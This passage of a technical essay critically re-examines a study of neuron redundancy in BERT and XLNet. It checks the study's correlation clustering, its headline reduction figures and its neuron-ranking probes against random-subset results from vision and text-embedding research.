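The correlation is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one is a mirror image of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Dalvi and colleagues then convert it to a distance:

distance(x, y) = 1 − |corr(x, y)|.

Because the distance uses the absolute value of the correlation, perfectly negatively correlated neurons are at distance 0, just like exact copies. A comment in NeuroX, the authors' toolkit for analyzing neurons, explains that two neurons that correlate in opposite directions may represent the same knowledge. A linear probe can use either one by flipping the sign of a weight.

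Unlike CKA, correlation ignores how much a neuron varies. In the earlier four-word example, layers X and Y had a CKA score of 0.94 although only X recorded grammatical number. Neuron 1 is identical in the two layers, so its two copies are at distance 0. Neuron 2 in layer X and neuron 2 in layer Y are each uncorrelated with every other neuron. The method would therefore keep three of the four neurons, including the one that records number.

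Comparing individual neurons misses information that two layers share but store along different axes. Suppose a layer has 768 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and a second layer contains the same vectors after a random rotation. CKA between the layers is 1, and a linear probe can read the same information from both. Yet a neuron in one layer typically has a correlation of about 0.03 with a neuron in the other, so the method would treat all 1,536 neurons as distinct unless the threshold were very loose.

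### Merging neurons into groups

The grouping starts with every neuron in a group of its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. This requires a distance between groups as well as between neurons. Dalvi and colleagues use average linkage, which SciPy, the scientific computing library that NeuroX relies on, defines as

d(U, V) = Σᵢ Σⱼ distance(uᵢ, vⱼ) / (|U| · |V|),

the average over all pairs with one neuron from group U and one from group V. Merging stops when the two closest groups are farther apart than the clustering threshold, c_t.

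Take three neurons, A, B and C:

| Pair | Absolute correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A and B are closest, at distance 0.1, so they merge first. The distance from C to this group is the average of 0.5 and 0.8, or 0.65. With c_t = 0.3, merging stops before C joins, which leaves two groups. With c_t = 0.7, all three neurons form one group, even though B and C barely correlate.

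The final step keeps one randomly chosen neuron from each group and discards the others. Suppose c_t is 0.7 and B is the neuron kept. The square of a correlation gives the share of one neuron's variance that a linear formula can predict from the other, so B predicts 81% of A's variance but only 4% of C's. The probe therefore loses most of C's signal unless neurons from other groups supply it.

According to SciPy's documentation, the threshold limits the cophenetic distance between two neurons, which is the distance at which their groups first merged. For B and C this is 0.65, so they share a group at c_t = 0.7 even though they are 0.8 apart. Dalvi and colleagues describe c_t as controlling the maximum distance between any two members of a group, but average linkage does not enforce that maximum. Complete linkage, which measures the distance between two groups by their farthest pair, would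 enforce it and keep C separate.

The threshold therefore determines how strongly correlated the neurons in a group must be. At c_t = 0.3, two groups can merge only if the absolute correlations between their members average at least 0.7. At a correlation of 0.7, one neuron accounts for 49% of another's variance. The required average falls to 0.3 at c_t = 0.7, which corresponds to 9% of the variance, and to 0.1 at c_t = 0.9, which corresponds to 1%. Calling the neurons in a group "highly correlated" is reasonable at c_t = 0.3 but not at 0.7 or 0.9.

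Dalvi and colleagues also tried k-means and DBSCAN, and saw no noticeable difference in the groups. They call their own method correlation clustering, a name they take from an older problem about graphs. In that problem, every pair of items is labeled "similar" or "different", and the goal is to find the grouping that contradicts the fewest labels. It involves no graded distances or merging threshold. If "similar" meant an absolute correlation of at least 0.3, then A would be similar to both B and C, while B and C would be different. Every grouping would contradict at least one label, and putting A with B would contradict as many labels as putting A with C. Average linkage prefers A and B because it uses the sizes of the correlations.

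The same four researchers had earlier used correlation to find neurons worth keeping. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), written with two others, they trained several models on the same task from different starting weights and different data. They hypothesized that separately trained models share the neurons that matter most, so they scored each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model. They treated a close match between models as a sign of importance, whereas the clustering method treats a close match within one model as a sign of redundancy. These readings are compatible because a signal may be essential to a task even if the model has several copies of it, and the clustering method tries to keep one.

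### How many neurons remain at each threshold

The clustering uses no task labels, but Dalvi and colleagues judge its results by task performance. They conclude that the discarded neurons were redundant if a probe trained on the reduced set is about as accurate as one trained on all the neurons. The number of groups differs from task to task, so for these results they evidently clustered the neurons separately on each task's data, not just once on the Penn Treebank sample. For the sentence-level tasks, that means using [CLS] vectors from models fine-tuned on the task.

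The averages below are calculated from their results for each task, separately for the four word-level and seven sentence-level tasks. Scores are in percent.

| Model and tasks | Score, all 9,984 neurons | Neurons at c_t = 0.3 | Score | Neurons at c_t = 0.7 | Score | Neurons at c_t = 0.9 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word-level | 93.0 | 2,566 | 93.9 | 792 | 93.8 | 402 | 92.1 |
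| XLNet, word-level | 93.0 | 3,641 | 93.4 | 830 | 93.7 | 442 | 92.3 |
| BERT, sentence-level | 85.6 | 6,289 | 85.1 | 1,885 | 85.0 | 805 | 61.3 |
| XLNet, sentence-level | 84.8 | 6,082 | 85.8 | 1,906 | 85.5 | 808 | 72.0 |

For their headline result, Dalvi and colleagues set c_t = 0.7 and report removing 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% of those in XLNet without losing accuracy. BERT's average score over all eleven tasks goes from 88.3% to 88.2%, and XLNet's from 87.8% to 88.5%. The 85% and 92% figures are not directly comparable because the first is based on an average neuron count over all eleven tasks and the second on a count for only the word-level tasks. Within each group of tasks, the two models keep nearly the same number of neurons at this threshold.

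The two models differ more at stricter thresholds, but which one has more redundancy depends on the tasks. At c_t = 0.1, groups merge only if the absolute correlations between their members average at least 0.9. On the word-level tasks, the method then keeps an average of 6,811 neurons in BERT and 9,007 in XLNet, so it discards about 32% of BERT's neurons and 10% of XLNet's. On the sentence-level tasks, it discards more from XLNet, keeping an average of 8,793 neurons in BERT and 8,216 in XLNet, or discarding about 12% and 18% respectively.

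On the word-level tasks, removing neurons often improves the probe's accuracy. For BERT on CCG supertagging, accuracy is 89.8% with all the neurons and 91.6% with the 792 that remain at c_t = 0.7. The smaller probe likely does better because it overfits less, with about 1 million weights instead of 12.7 million. The improvement shows that the larger probe used its extra inputs poorly, but the removed neurons may still carry information that the remaining ones lack.

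Of the word-level tasks, chunking loses the most accuracy under aggressive clustering. BERT's chunking accuracy peaks at 95.2% at c_t = 0.4, then falls to 94.1% at c_t = 0.7 and 91.0% at c_t = 0.9, when only 357 neurons remain. Part-of-speech tagging still reaches 95.6% at c_t = 0.9, almost the same as with all the neurons.

Results on some sentence-level tasks are noisier. BERT's accuracy on RTE is 70.0% with all the neurons, 66.4% at c_t = 0.5 and 69.0% at c_t = 0.7, even though c_t = 0.7 keeps far fewer neurons than c_t = 0.5. On 277 sentence pairs, the rise from 66.4% to 69.0% equals seven more correct answers. The method also picks each group's representative at random, and the published results give only one score per setting, so they don't show how much scores vary between picks.

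### Why the sentence-level scores collapse

At c_t = 0.9, the sentence-level tasks keep about twice as many neurons as the word-level tasks but lose far more accuracy. One probable reason is how the method handles neurons whose values never change.

In the embedding layer, all 768 neurons of the [CLS] vector are constant, so calculating their correlation with any other neuron means dividing zero by zero. NeuroX replaces the undefined result with 0, which puts a constant neuron at distance 1 from every other neuron. At any threshold below 1, each constant neuron therefore stays in a group of its own. If the study used the same procedure, every reduced set for a sentence-level task contains 768 neurons that carry no information.

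The published counts fit this explanation closely. All fourteen are a little above 768 at c_t = 0.9:

| Task | BERT neurons kept | Minus 768 | Score | Score, all neurons | XLNet neurons kept | Minus 768 | Score | Score, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 778 | 10 | 56.5 | 90.5 | 799 | 31 | 84.4 | 93.2 |
| MRPC | 812 | 44 | 70.3 | 85.8 | 790 | 22 | 75.0 | 86.5 |
| MNLI | 798 | 30 | 53.2 | 81.7 | 805 | 37 | 65.8 | 78.9 |
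| QNLI | 797 | 29 | 80.0 | 90.3 | 839 | 71 | 79.7 | 89.1 |
| QQP | 814 | 46 | 77.6 | 91.2 | 791 | 23 | 88.3 | 87.4 |
| RTE | 854 | 86 | 59.2 | 70.0 | 832 | 64 | 63.9 | 69.7 |
| STS-B | 785 | 17 | 32.5 | 89.5 | 801 | 33 | 46.6 | 89.0 |

On this reading, BERT's probe for SST-2 has only 10 useful inputs at c_t = 0.9. Its accuracy is 56.5%, not much better than the 50.9% of a probe trained on the constant embedding layer. By contrast, XLNet's probe for QQP would need only 23 useful neurons to outperform the probe trained on all 9,984.

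The constant neurons also inflate the counts at lower thresholds. BERT's sentence-level probes keep 1,885 neurons on average at c_t = 0.7, and 768 of these would be constants, which no probe needs. The method therefore understates how many neurons can be removed for these tasks, because it keeps any neuron that is not correlated with another, even a useless one.

### Where the groups lie in the network

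To see which layers share signals, Dalvi and colleagues examined the groups at c_t = 0.3, a threshold they chose to avoid aggressive merging. They plotted the activations of several neurons from one group over two sentences and found the patterns similar but not identical. They then counted the groups that stayed within one layer, covered two or three neighboring layers, or extended farther. About 95% contained neurons from a single layer or from adjacent layers, so they concluded that most redundancy is local.

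*Exploiting Redundancy in Pre-trained Language Models for Efficient Transfer Learning* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, states that the count comes from the sentence-level tasks. This matters because clustering at c_t = 0.3 leaves many neurons in these tasks in groups of one, which always lie within a single layer.

The published counts give a minimum for the number of groups that contain only one neuron. For MRPC, BERT's 9,984 neurons form 7,328 groups. If every group had at least two neurons, BERT would need at least 14,656, which is 4,672 more than it has, so at least 4,672 groups contain a single neuron. By the same calculation, single neurons make up at least 41% of the groups in BERT and 38% in XLNet across all seven tasks. If the 95% includes them, a large part of it consists of neurons that have no close match and are therefore not redundant.

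The percentage is also of groups rather than neurons, so a group of one has as much weight as a group of thirteen. BERT's sentence-level tasks have 6,289 groups on average. If 95% of these contained one neuron each, the other 5% would contain about 4,000 neurons, or 40% of the total. This case is extreme, but it shows that the share of neurons with close matches in distant layers could be much higher than 5%.

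### The argument for narrower models

Dalvi and colleagues took the local groups as a reason to compress models by making layers narrower instead of removing layers. If several of a layer's 768 neurons carry nearly the same signal, a narrower layer could carry all of its distinct signals. If most groups had linked distant layers, that would have suggested that whole stretches of the network repeat earlier ones, and removing layers would have made more sense. Dalvi and colleagues stated in the earlier version that neurons are more redundant within a layer than across layers. In the final version, they suggested more cautiously that reducing layer size might be more effective, which pruning and distillation experiments can test.

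The 95% figure is weak support for this advice because it combines two patterns that favor different changes. Suppose neuron 300 has almost the same values in layers 4, 5 and 6. Its three copies form a local group, but each layer contains only one of them. Deleting neuron 300 from all three layers would remove the signal entirely, while removing one of the layers would leave two copies. Only groups with at least two neurons from the same layer support making layers narrower.

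Many groups probably run across layers. Because of the skip connections, neuron 300 in layer 5 starts out as a copy of neuron 300 in layer 4. In the word-level results, BERT keeps between 748 and 795 neurons at c_t = 0.7 and 0.8, close to the 768 in a single layer. The method would produce roughly that number if most groups consisted of one coordinate across the layers.

Skip connections also limit how a designer can narrow a model, because they add vectors that must have the same length. Deleting neuron 300 from layer 5 alone would break the addition, so the designer has to delete it from every layer or insert matrices that convert between widths. The clustering method can keep neuron 300 from layer 5 and neuron 12 from layer 9, because the probe accepts any list of numbers. Finding a small set of inputs for a probe therefore doesn't provide a design for a narrower transformer.

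## What the 85% and 92% figures measure

Dalvi and colleagues report that clustering at a threshold of 0.7 removes 85% of the neurons in BERT and 92% of those in XLNet without losing accuracy. Their counts for individual tasks show that the gap between the models comes from averaging over different tasks. The counts also raise doubts about how much the clustering contributes, since a probe might do just as well with an ordinary layer, or perhaps with neurons picked at random.

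### The same tasks for both models

XLNet's 92% is higher because it covers only the four word-level tasks, which keep fewer neurons, although the accuracy beside it, 88.5%, covers all eleven. Averaging the published counts over the same tasks for both models gives these figures at c_t = 0.7:

| Tasks averaged | BERT neurons kept | BERT neurons removed | XLNet neurons kept | XLNet neurons removed |
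|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven | 1,488 | 85.1% | 1,514 | 84.8% |
| Four word-level | 792 | 92.1% | 830 | 91.7% |
| Seven sentence-level | 1,885 | 81.1% | 1,906 | 80.9% |

XLNet's apparent lead disappears, and BERT loses slightly more neurons in every row. The mismatch is larger at some stricter thresholds. At c_t = 0.5, the printed averages imply reductions of 72% for BERT and 82% for XLNet, but XLNet's reduction over all eleven tasks is 69%.

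The eleven-task figures may be too low for both models, because the sentence-level sets probably include 768 constant neurons. Without those neurons, the reduction would rise to 90.0% for BERT and 89.7% for XLNet.

The paper's abstract also reports that a user can remove at least 92% of the neurons when only one task matters. This figure comes from a separate experiment that ranks neurons for each task. Chunking with BERT needed the most neurons in that experiment, 750, which leaves out 92.5% of the network.

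### One layer leaves out just as much

A single layer has 768 of the 9,984 neurons, so a probe that uses only one layer already leaves out 12/13 of them, or 92.3%. The table compares the average scores of such probes with those of the clustered sets, calculated from the published results.

| Model and tasks | Score, all neurons | Clustered neurons at c_t = 0.7 | Score | Single layer (768 neurons) | Score |
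|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word-level | 93.0 | 792 | 93.8 | layer 6 | 94.1 |
| XLNet, word-level | 93.0 | 830 | 93.7 | layer 4 | 94.1 |
| BERT, sentence-level | 85.6 | 1,885 | 85.0 | layer 12 | 85.2 |
| XLNet, sentence-level | 84.8 | 1,906 | 85.5 | layer 12 | 85.8 |

BERT's layer 6 scores 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging, 93.4% on semantic tagging, 91.6% on CCG supertagging and 94.9% on chunking. The clustered neurons score 96.2%, 93.2%, 91.6% and 94.1% on the same tasks. These differences are too small to rank the two approaches, because the oracle's score on word-level tasks varies by up to 0.7 points between experiments.

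The comparison is somewhat unfair to clustering, which uses no labels, whereas choosing layer 6 requires knowing how well each layer does on the tasks. A user who took the last layer would average 92.6% on the word-level tasks with BERT and 87.8% with XLNet, and the XLNet figure is well below that of the clustered set. Clustering is therefore a fairly safe way to pick features without testing every layer. But if one intact layer does as well as the clustered set, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that clustering has identified the neurons that repeat one another.

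### A better reference than the oracle

The claim of no lost accuracy also depends on the oracle, the probe trained on all the neurons, which is easy to beat. On the word-level tasks, Dalvi and colleagues trained BERT probes on 36 reduced sets of neurons, one for each combination of four tasks and nine thresholds. Twenty-nine of these probes scored higher than the oracle.

A stricter test compares the set at c_t = 0.7 with the best score for the same task at any threshold. BERT then loses 0.2 points on part-of-speech tagging, 0.1 on semantic tagging, nothing on CCG supertagging and 1.1 on chunking. Across all eleven tasks, BERT averages 88.2% at c_t = 0.7 and 88.5% at the best threshold for each task, while XLNet averages 88.5% and 88.8%. Both models therefore lose about 0.3 points on average, rather than showing "no loss", but the practical conclusion still holds for most tasks.

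The weak oracle is more of a problem for interpreting the result, because removing neurons can reduce overfitting and so hide a loss of information. Dalvi and colleagues used the same regularization strength for 9,984 inputs as for a few hundred. Tuning it separately for each set of inputs would probably raise the oracle's score and give a better estimate of how much information the removed neurons held.

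### Why the number of groups settles near 768

For the word-level tasks, the number of groups doesn't fall steadily as the threshold loosens. These are averages over the four tasks:

| Clustering threshold | Groups in BERT | Groups in XLNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,730 | 2,584 |
| 0.5 | 1,211 | 1,754 |
| 0.6 | 874 | 1,085 |
| 0.7 | 792 | 830 |
| 0.8 | 758 | 771 |
| 0.9 | 402 | 442 |

In BERT, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 eliminates 337 groups, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 eliminates only 34. The next step eliminates 356. XLNet's count also falls more slowly near 770 before dropping sharply.

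The slowdown occurs close to 768, the width of one layer. Skip connections could produce that number, since grouping each coordinate with its copies in all 13 layers would give exactly 768 groups. At stricter thresholds, a coordinate may change too much across layers for its copies to form a single group. BERT's 2,566 groups at c_t = 0.3 would then average a little more than three per coordinate.

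If this explanation is right, the word-level reduction of about 92% largely reflects the number of layers. Keeping one of the thirteen copies of each coordinate removes 12/13 of the neurons, whatever the coordinates represent. BERT-large has 25 levels of representation, so the same pattern would produce a reduction of 24/25, or 96%, even if the larger model had not learned anything more repetitively. Dalvi and colleagues could not run the large models because of limited computing resources.

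The sentence-level counts don't level off in the same way. Excluding the 768 constant neurons, BERT's average count falls from 1,117 at c_t = 0.7 to 449 at 0.8 and 37 at 0.9. Fine-tuning may explain the difference. If it trains many coordinates of the [CLS] vector to vary with the answer, those coordinates will correlate with one another and their groups will merge.

All of this is inferred from the number of groups, since the published tables don't list their members. The study's code is public, so a researcher could rerun the clustering and count how many groups contain only one coordinate number. If most groups mix different coordinates, the number of groups is close to 768 only by coincidence. Running the same analysis on a randomly initialized BERT would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture alone.

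### Random neurons in BERT

Dalvi and colleagues don't report a probe trained on the same number of neurons picked at random from the whole network. Without this comparison, it is unclear whether the clustered set does well because it avoids repetition or because almost any 800 neurons would be enough.

If groups do follow coordinates, clustering at c_t = 0.7 would give the probe about one copy of each of the 768 coordinates. A random set of 792 neurons would repeat some coordinates and miss others, covering only about 500 on average. If a probe did equally well with both sets, avoiding repetition would have helped it little.

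Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), who include three of the redundancy study's four authors, ran the closest test on BERT in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. They trained linear classifiers to recognize one part of speech at a time using 30 to 100 neurons, chosen either at random or by methods that rank neurons by relevance. They then averaged accuracy over the parts of speech and BERT's layers.

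| Neurons | Random choice | Best ranking method |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 81% | 95% |
| 50 | 86% | 97% |
| 70 | 89% | 98% |
| 100 | 92% | 98% |

With 100 neurons (13% of one layer, or 1% of the network), randomly chosen neurons score 6 points below those selected by the best ranking, compared with 14 points below at 30 neurons. The classifier using random neurons still makes about four times as many errors. Since the gap shrinks as neurons are added, a random set of 800 might come close to a carefully chosen one, but the experiment stops at 100. Recognizing one part of speech is also easier than choosing among the 44 tags in the redundancy study.

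Fan and colleagues attribute the good random scores to the classifier's ability to memorize the task. The scores could also be good because many neurons carry some information about parts of speech. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, found syntax widely distributed across neurons in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Both explanations could be partly right, and training the same classifiers on random labels would help distinguish them.

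The way researchers test a random subset can reverse the result. Durrani and colleagues kept 20% of the neurons and set the others to zero without retraining the probe. Accuracy was low with random neurons and much higher with top-ranked ones. A probe trained on all the neurons spreads its weights across them, including those later set to zero, while a new probe can learn to use only the neurons that remain. The low score therefore doesn't show that the random neurons lack the information.

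Accuracy also depends on the type of probe. According to *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), a suitable probe given randomly ranked neurons sometimes beats a second probe given the neurons that second probe ranks highest. Good accuracy on a small set of neurons can therefore reflect the probe as much as the choice of neurons.

In *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) fine-tuned BERT-base on sentence-level GLUE tasks, then made predictions from just two or three coordinates of the final [CLS] vector, without retraining the output layer. On SST-2, they tried 75 random triples. The triple that did best on validation data reached 94.3% on the test data, compared with 94.8% for all 768 coordinates. The fifth-best still reached 92.9%, so good triples are not rare for this task.

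However, these are the best random draws, and a typical draw may be much worse. Trying more triples also matters more on harder tasks. On MNLI, where the full vector scores 83.2%, the best triple scored 71.2% when Fukuhata and Kano tried 75 triples and 78.8% when they tried 752.

Their results also support the view that fine-tuning creates much of this redundancy. When they froze BERT and trained only two new layers on top, accuracy fell to 78.4% on SST-2 and 54.5% on MNLI.

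### Random subsets in vision models

The most thorough study of random subsets of neurons, *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023), uses networks trained to classify images. The researchers trained linear probes for other image tasks on random subsets of the layer just below the output, drawing five subsets of each size. With 20% of that layer's neurons in ResNet50, a standard image classifier, accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset was within 5% of the full layer's.

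They define diffused redundancy as

DR = 1 − f / N,

where N is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest subset size whose average accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the full layer's. With that fraction set at 90%, ResNet50 has a DR of 0.90 on CIFAR-10. Its layer has 2,048 neurons, so about 205 random ones are enough.

The table gives DR for six networks at the 90% level and the number of neurons calculated from each DR. The Flowers dataset has 102 classes.

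| Network | Neurons in the layer | DR, CIFAR-10 | Neurons needed | DR, Flowers | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 | 115 | 0.50 | 192 |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 0.70 | 115 | 0.50 | 192 |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 | 102 | 0.50 | 256 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 205 | 0.20 | 1,638 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 102 | 0.50 | 1,024 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 205 | 0.80 | 819 |

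On CIFAR-10, the networks need roughly 100 to 200 neurons, though their layers have between 384 and 4,096. Wider layers have higher redundancy percentages mainly because there are more neurons to leave out. Pooling 13 layers similarly raises the 85% and 92% figures for BERT and XLNet by increasing the total number of neurons. The number of neurons a task needs is easier to compare across models.

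Nanda and colleagues use principal components, the directions in which a layer's activations vary most, to explain why random subsets of neurons work well. Once k exceeded about 20% of the neurons in ResNet50's layer, a probe on k random neurons did about as well as a probe on the top k components. A probe on the k smallest components did much worse. Random neurons can therefore capture the main directions of variation even when no neuron is a copy of another.

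Nanda and colleagues also trained probes on random weighted sums of all the layer's neurons, and these did significantly worse than probes on the same number of randomly chosen original neurons. If a layer's neurons were arbitrary axes in its space, the two methods should have performed about equally well.

Redundancy also depended on the layer's width. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower final layers, a probe needed a larger share of the neurons, chosen at random, to perform nearly as well as it did on the full layer. With eight neurons in the layer, it needed around 90% of them.

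The image study names two differences from the work of Dalvi and colleagues, who pool neurons from every layer and select them for each task. The image study finds redundancy within a single layer and chooses neurons at random. The difference in selection applies to the task-specific results but only partly to the 85% figure, which comes from clustering without labels and picking randomly within each group. The studies also set different standards for accuracy. A DR of 0.90 in the table allows a tenth of the accuracy to be lost, whereas the 85% figure is supposed to involve no loss.

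A small average loss in accuracy can hide larger losses on some classes. In the image models, a few classes accounted for a disproportionate share of the accuracy lost by dropping neurons. Dalvi and colleagues report only overall accuracy for the reduced sets, so accuracy on rare part-of-speech tags or some of the 1,272 CCG supertags could fall without much effect on the published scores.

### Text embeddings cut to half their size

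Text embedding models provide a test closer to BERT. They are usually transformers trained further to represent a whole passage as a single vector. Search engines compare these vectors to find relevant documents. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) deleted random coordinates from the vectors of six such models and evaluated them on 26 tasks. With half the coordinates removed, the models kept about 95% of their performance in classification and 90% in retrieval. Results were similar across ten random choices of coordinates.

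Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found that embedding models that take instructions lost little performance when only the first quarter of the coordinates were kept. Keeping random coordinates instead led to the same conclusions. With just two of its 3,584 coordinates, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 on classification, slightly above the 75.7 that the smaller E5-large scored with all 1,024 of its own.

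They also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the vectors, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary between similar texts. For the [CLS] vectors of BERT-large, which have 1,024 coordinates, the estimate was about 21. This suggests that most coordinates do not vary independently of the rest. A linear probe could still need more than 21 neurons, because the vectors can lie on a curved surface that extends in many more directions.

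How much a user can delete depends on the task. Classification may need only a few distinctions, while retrieval has to separate a relevant document from many similar ones. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026) reduced both the number of coordinates and the number of bits used to store each one. With 0.1% of the original storage, several models kept at least 99% of their classification score. gte-Qwen2 kept only 52% of its retrieval score at that size, but 96% with 1% of the storage.

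Some developers train embedding models specifically to tolerate truncation. Matryoshka Representation Learning applies the training objective to the first 64 coordinates, the first 128 and so on, as well as to the full vector. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) tested whether models need this training to tolerate truncation. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they used the method, including a BERT-base pair and a BERT-large pair.

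They deleted coordinates from the end of each vector. The ordinary models almost always outperformed the Matryoshka ones until about 80% of the coordinates were gone, and the Matryoshka models did better only beyond that point. Nanda and colleagues found something similar in a ResNet50 trained with the Matryoshka method, where the specially trained first neurons outperformed random ones mainly when the subset was very small. Ordinary training evidently produces vectors that can lose most of their coordinates and still work, although both BERT models had first been trained further on sentence pairs.

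Later work gives a more mixed picture:

- *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) compared 96 combinations of settings. Halving the number of coordinates once made no statistically detectable difference, except at the step from 16 to 8, but halving it twice always did.
- *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) tested vectors from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. Both the first half of the coordinates and a random half did worse than the full vector.
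- *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) found that the first coordinates of three Matryoshka models grouped related texts better than coordinates in shuffled order. When training concentrates information in particular places, a random choice is no longer as good.

### Random removal without close copies

Nanda and colleagues trained some image models with a penalty on correlated activations and others with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Neither noticeably changed how well random subsets of neurons performed. If the subsets worked because neurons were near-copies, making neurons less correlated should have made the subsets perform worse. The 85% figure comes from clustering, which looks only for correlated pairs, so it may not count many neurons that a probe could do without.

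Takeshita and colleagues also found no strong link between correlation and robustness in text embeddings. They saved versions of a T5 model, another transformer, during additional training and deleted half the coordinates from each version's embeddings. The average correlation fell during training, but the halved embeddings kept about the same share of the full embeddings' performance. The test was weak because the average correlation varied only between roughly 0.09 and 0.10, leaving little room for an effect to appear.

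Their own explanation is that many coordinates reduce performance. They deleted coordinates one at a time, and for E5-large the average classification score rose in 430 of 1,024 cases. Random deletion would therefore remove harmful coordinates along with useful ones. Each deletion changed the score, which was about 0.714, by at most a few ten-thousandths, so many coordinates may be close to neutral. A coordinate that lowers the score is still redundant for the task, though it doesn't repeat information from other coordinates.

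## The smallest sets of neurons that suffice for a task

To find how few neurons a single task needs, Dalvi and colleagues ranked all 9,984 neurons of each model by the size of their weights in a probe trained on that task. Unlike clustering and random choice, this ranking takes the task into account. They then trained new probes on increasing numbers of top-ranked neurons until one came close to the oracle. Ten of BERT's neurons were enough for one task, and no task needed more than 750.

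### A ranking method from machine translation

The ranking method, linguistic correlation analysis, comes from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, which studied older recurrent networks that translate or predict text. The researchers looked for individual neurons that track grammar or meaning. In an English-to-French translation model, one neuron responded most strongly to the names of months, and another to negative words such as "no", "nothing" and "neither".

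The method starts with the same linear probe as the redundancy study. The two penalty terms in its loss, λ₁ Σ|θ| and λ₂ Σθ², together called an elastic net, differ in how they treat similar neurons. Suppose two neurons have identical values, and the probe needs a combined weight of 2 on them to recognize nouns. Putting all the weight on one neuron makes Σ|θ| equal 2 and Σθ² equal 4. Splitting it evenly leaves Σ|θ| at 2 but lowers Σθ² to 2, so the λ₂ term favors spreading weight across copies. The λ₁ term is the same for either split, but it drives small weights to zero, so with near-copies it tends to keep the better neuron and drop the other. The researchers wanted some of each effect because they expected to find both single-purpose neurons and groups that work together.

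After training, the method sorts the neurons by absolute weight, separately for each label. It then merges the lists in rounds. In each round it takes the top neurons for every label, just enough to make up a set percentage of that label's total absolute weight. The percentage starts small and rises from round to round. Here is a toy case with four neurons and two labels:

| Neuron | Absolute weight for "noun" | Absolute weight for "verb" |
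|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

At 50%, the method takes A for nouns and C for verbs. At 80%, it adds B for nouns and D for verbs. The final ranking is A and C, followed by B and D.

To check their rankings, the researchers kept only the top or bottom neurons. They either set the rest to zero and reused the old probe, or trained a new probe on the neurons they had kept. These are the accuracies for English part-of-speech tagging with the translation model, where the probe on all neurons scores 93.5%:

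| Neurons kept | Old probe, others set to zero | New probe |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |
| Top 20% | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5 | 87.2 |

The top neurons do better in every comparison, so the ranking is informative. But retraining shrinks the gap between the top and bottom fifths from 63 points to 4, so the bottom fifth evidently contains a lot of information about parts of speech that the old probe didn't need. The scores are also less impressive than they look, because giving each word its most frequent tag is 91.6% accurate, slightly better than a new probe on the top fifth.

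### Adding neurons until the probe is good enough

Nobody can test every possible set of neurons. A single BERT layer has 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets, as Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, point out. Linguistic correlation analysis reduces the search to a single ordered list. Durrani and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Train a probe on all the neurons. This is the oracle.
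2. Rank the neurons by the oracle's weights.
3. Train a new probe on the top 1% of neurons.
4. Add the next 1% and retrain, until the new probe's accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the oracle's.

Dalvi and colleagues used the same approach, enlarging the set in steps as small as ten neurons. Their stated minimum score for a set is 97% of the oracle's.

| Task | BERT neurons | Oracle | Score | XLNet neurons | Oracle | Score |
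|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS | 290 | 95.7 | 94.3 | 280 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| SEM | 330 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 290 | 92.2 | 91.1 |
| CCG | 330 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 690 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| Chunking | 750 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 660 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| SST-2 | 30 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 70 | 92.9 | 91.3 |
| MRPC | 190 | 86.3 | 85.0 | 170 | 85.8 | 85.0 |
| MNLI | 30 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 90 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| QNLI | 40 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 20 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
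| QQP | 10 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 20 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| RTE | 320 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 400 | 70.4 | 71.1 |
| STS-B | 290 | 89.6 | 88.3 | 300 | 88.9 | 86.6 |

The claim that at least 92% of neurons are redundant for any one task comes from BERT's 750 neurons for chunking, the largest set in this table. Every other set leaves out a larger share of neurons, up to 99.9% for QQP.

Removing these neurons lowers most of the scores, usually by about a point, although the paper's introduction says that a user can remove them "without any loss in task-specific performance". The largest drop for BERT is on SST-2, from 90.6% to 88.4%. That is about 19 more misjudged reviews out of 872, an increase in errors of almost a quarter. For many uses, this loss would be acceptable in exchange for a probe with 30 inputs.

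A 97% tolerance is especially generous for part-of-speech tagging, because it lets a probe lose 2.9 of the 6.1 points by which BERT's oracle outperforms its embedding layer.
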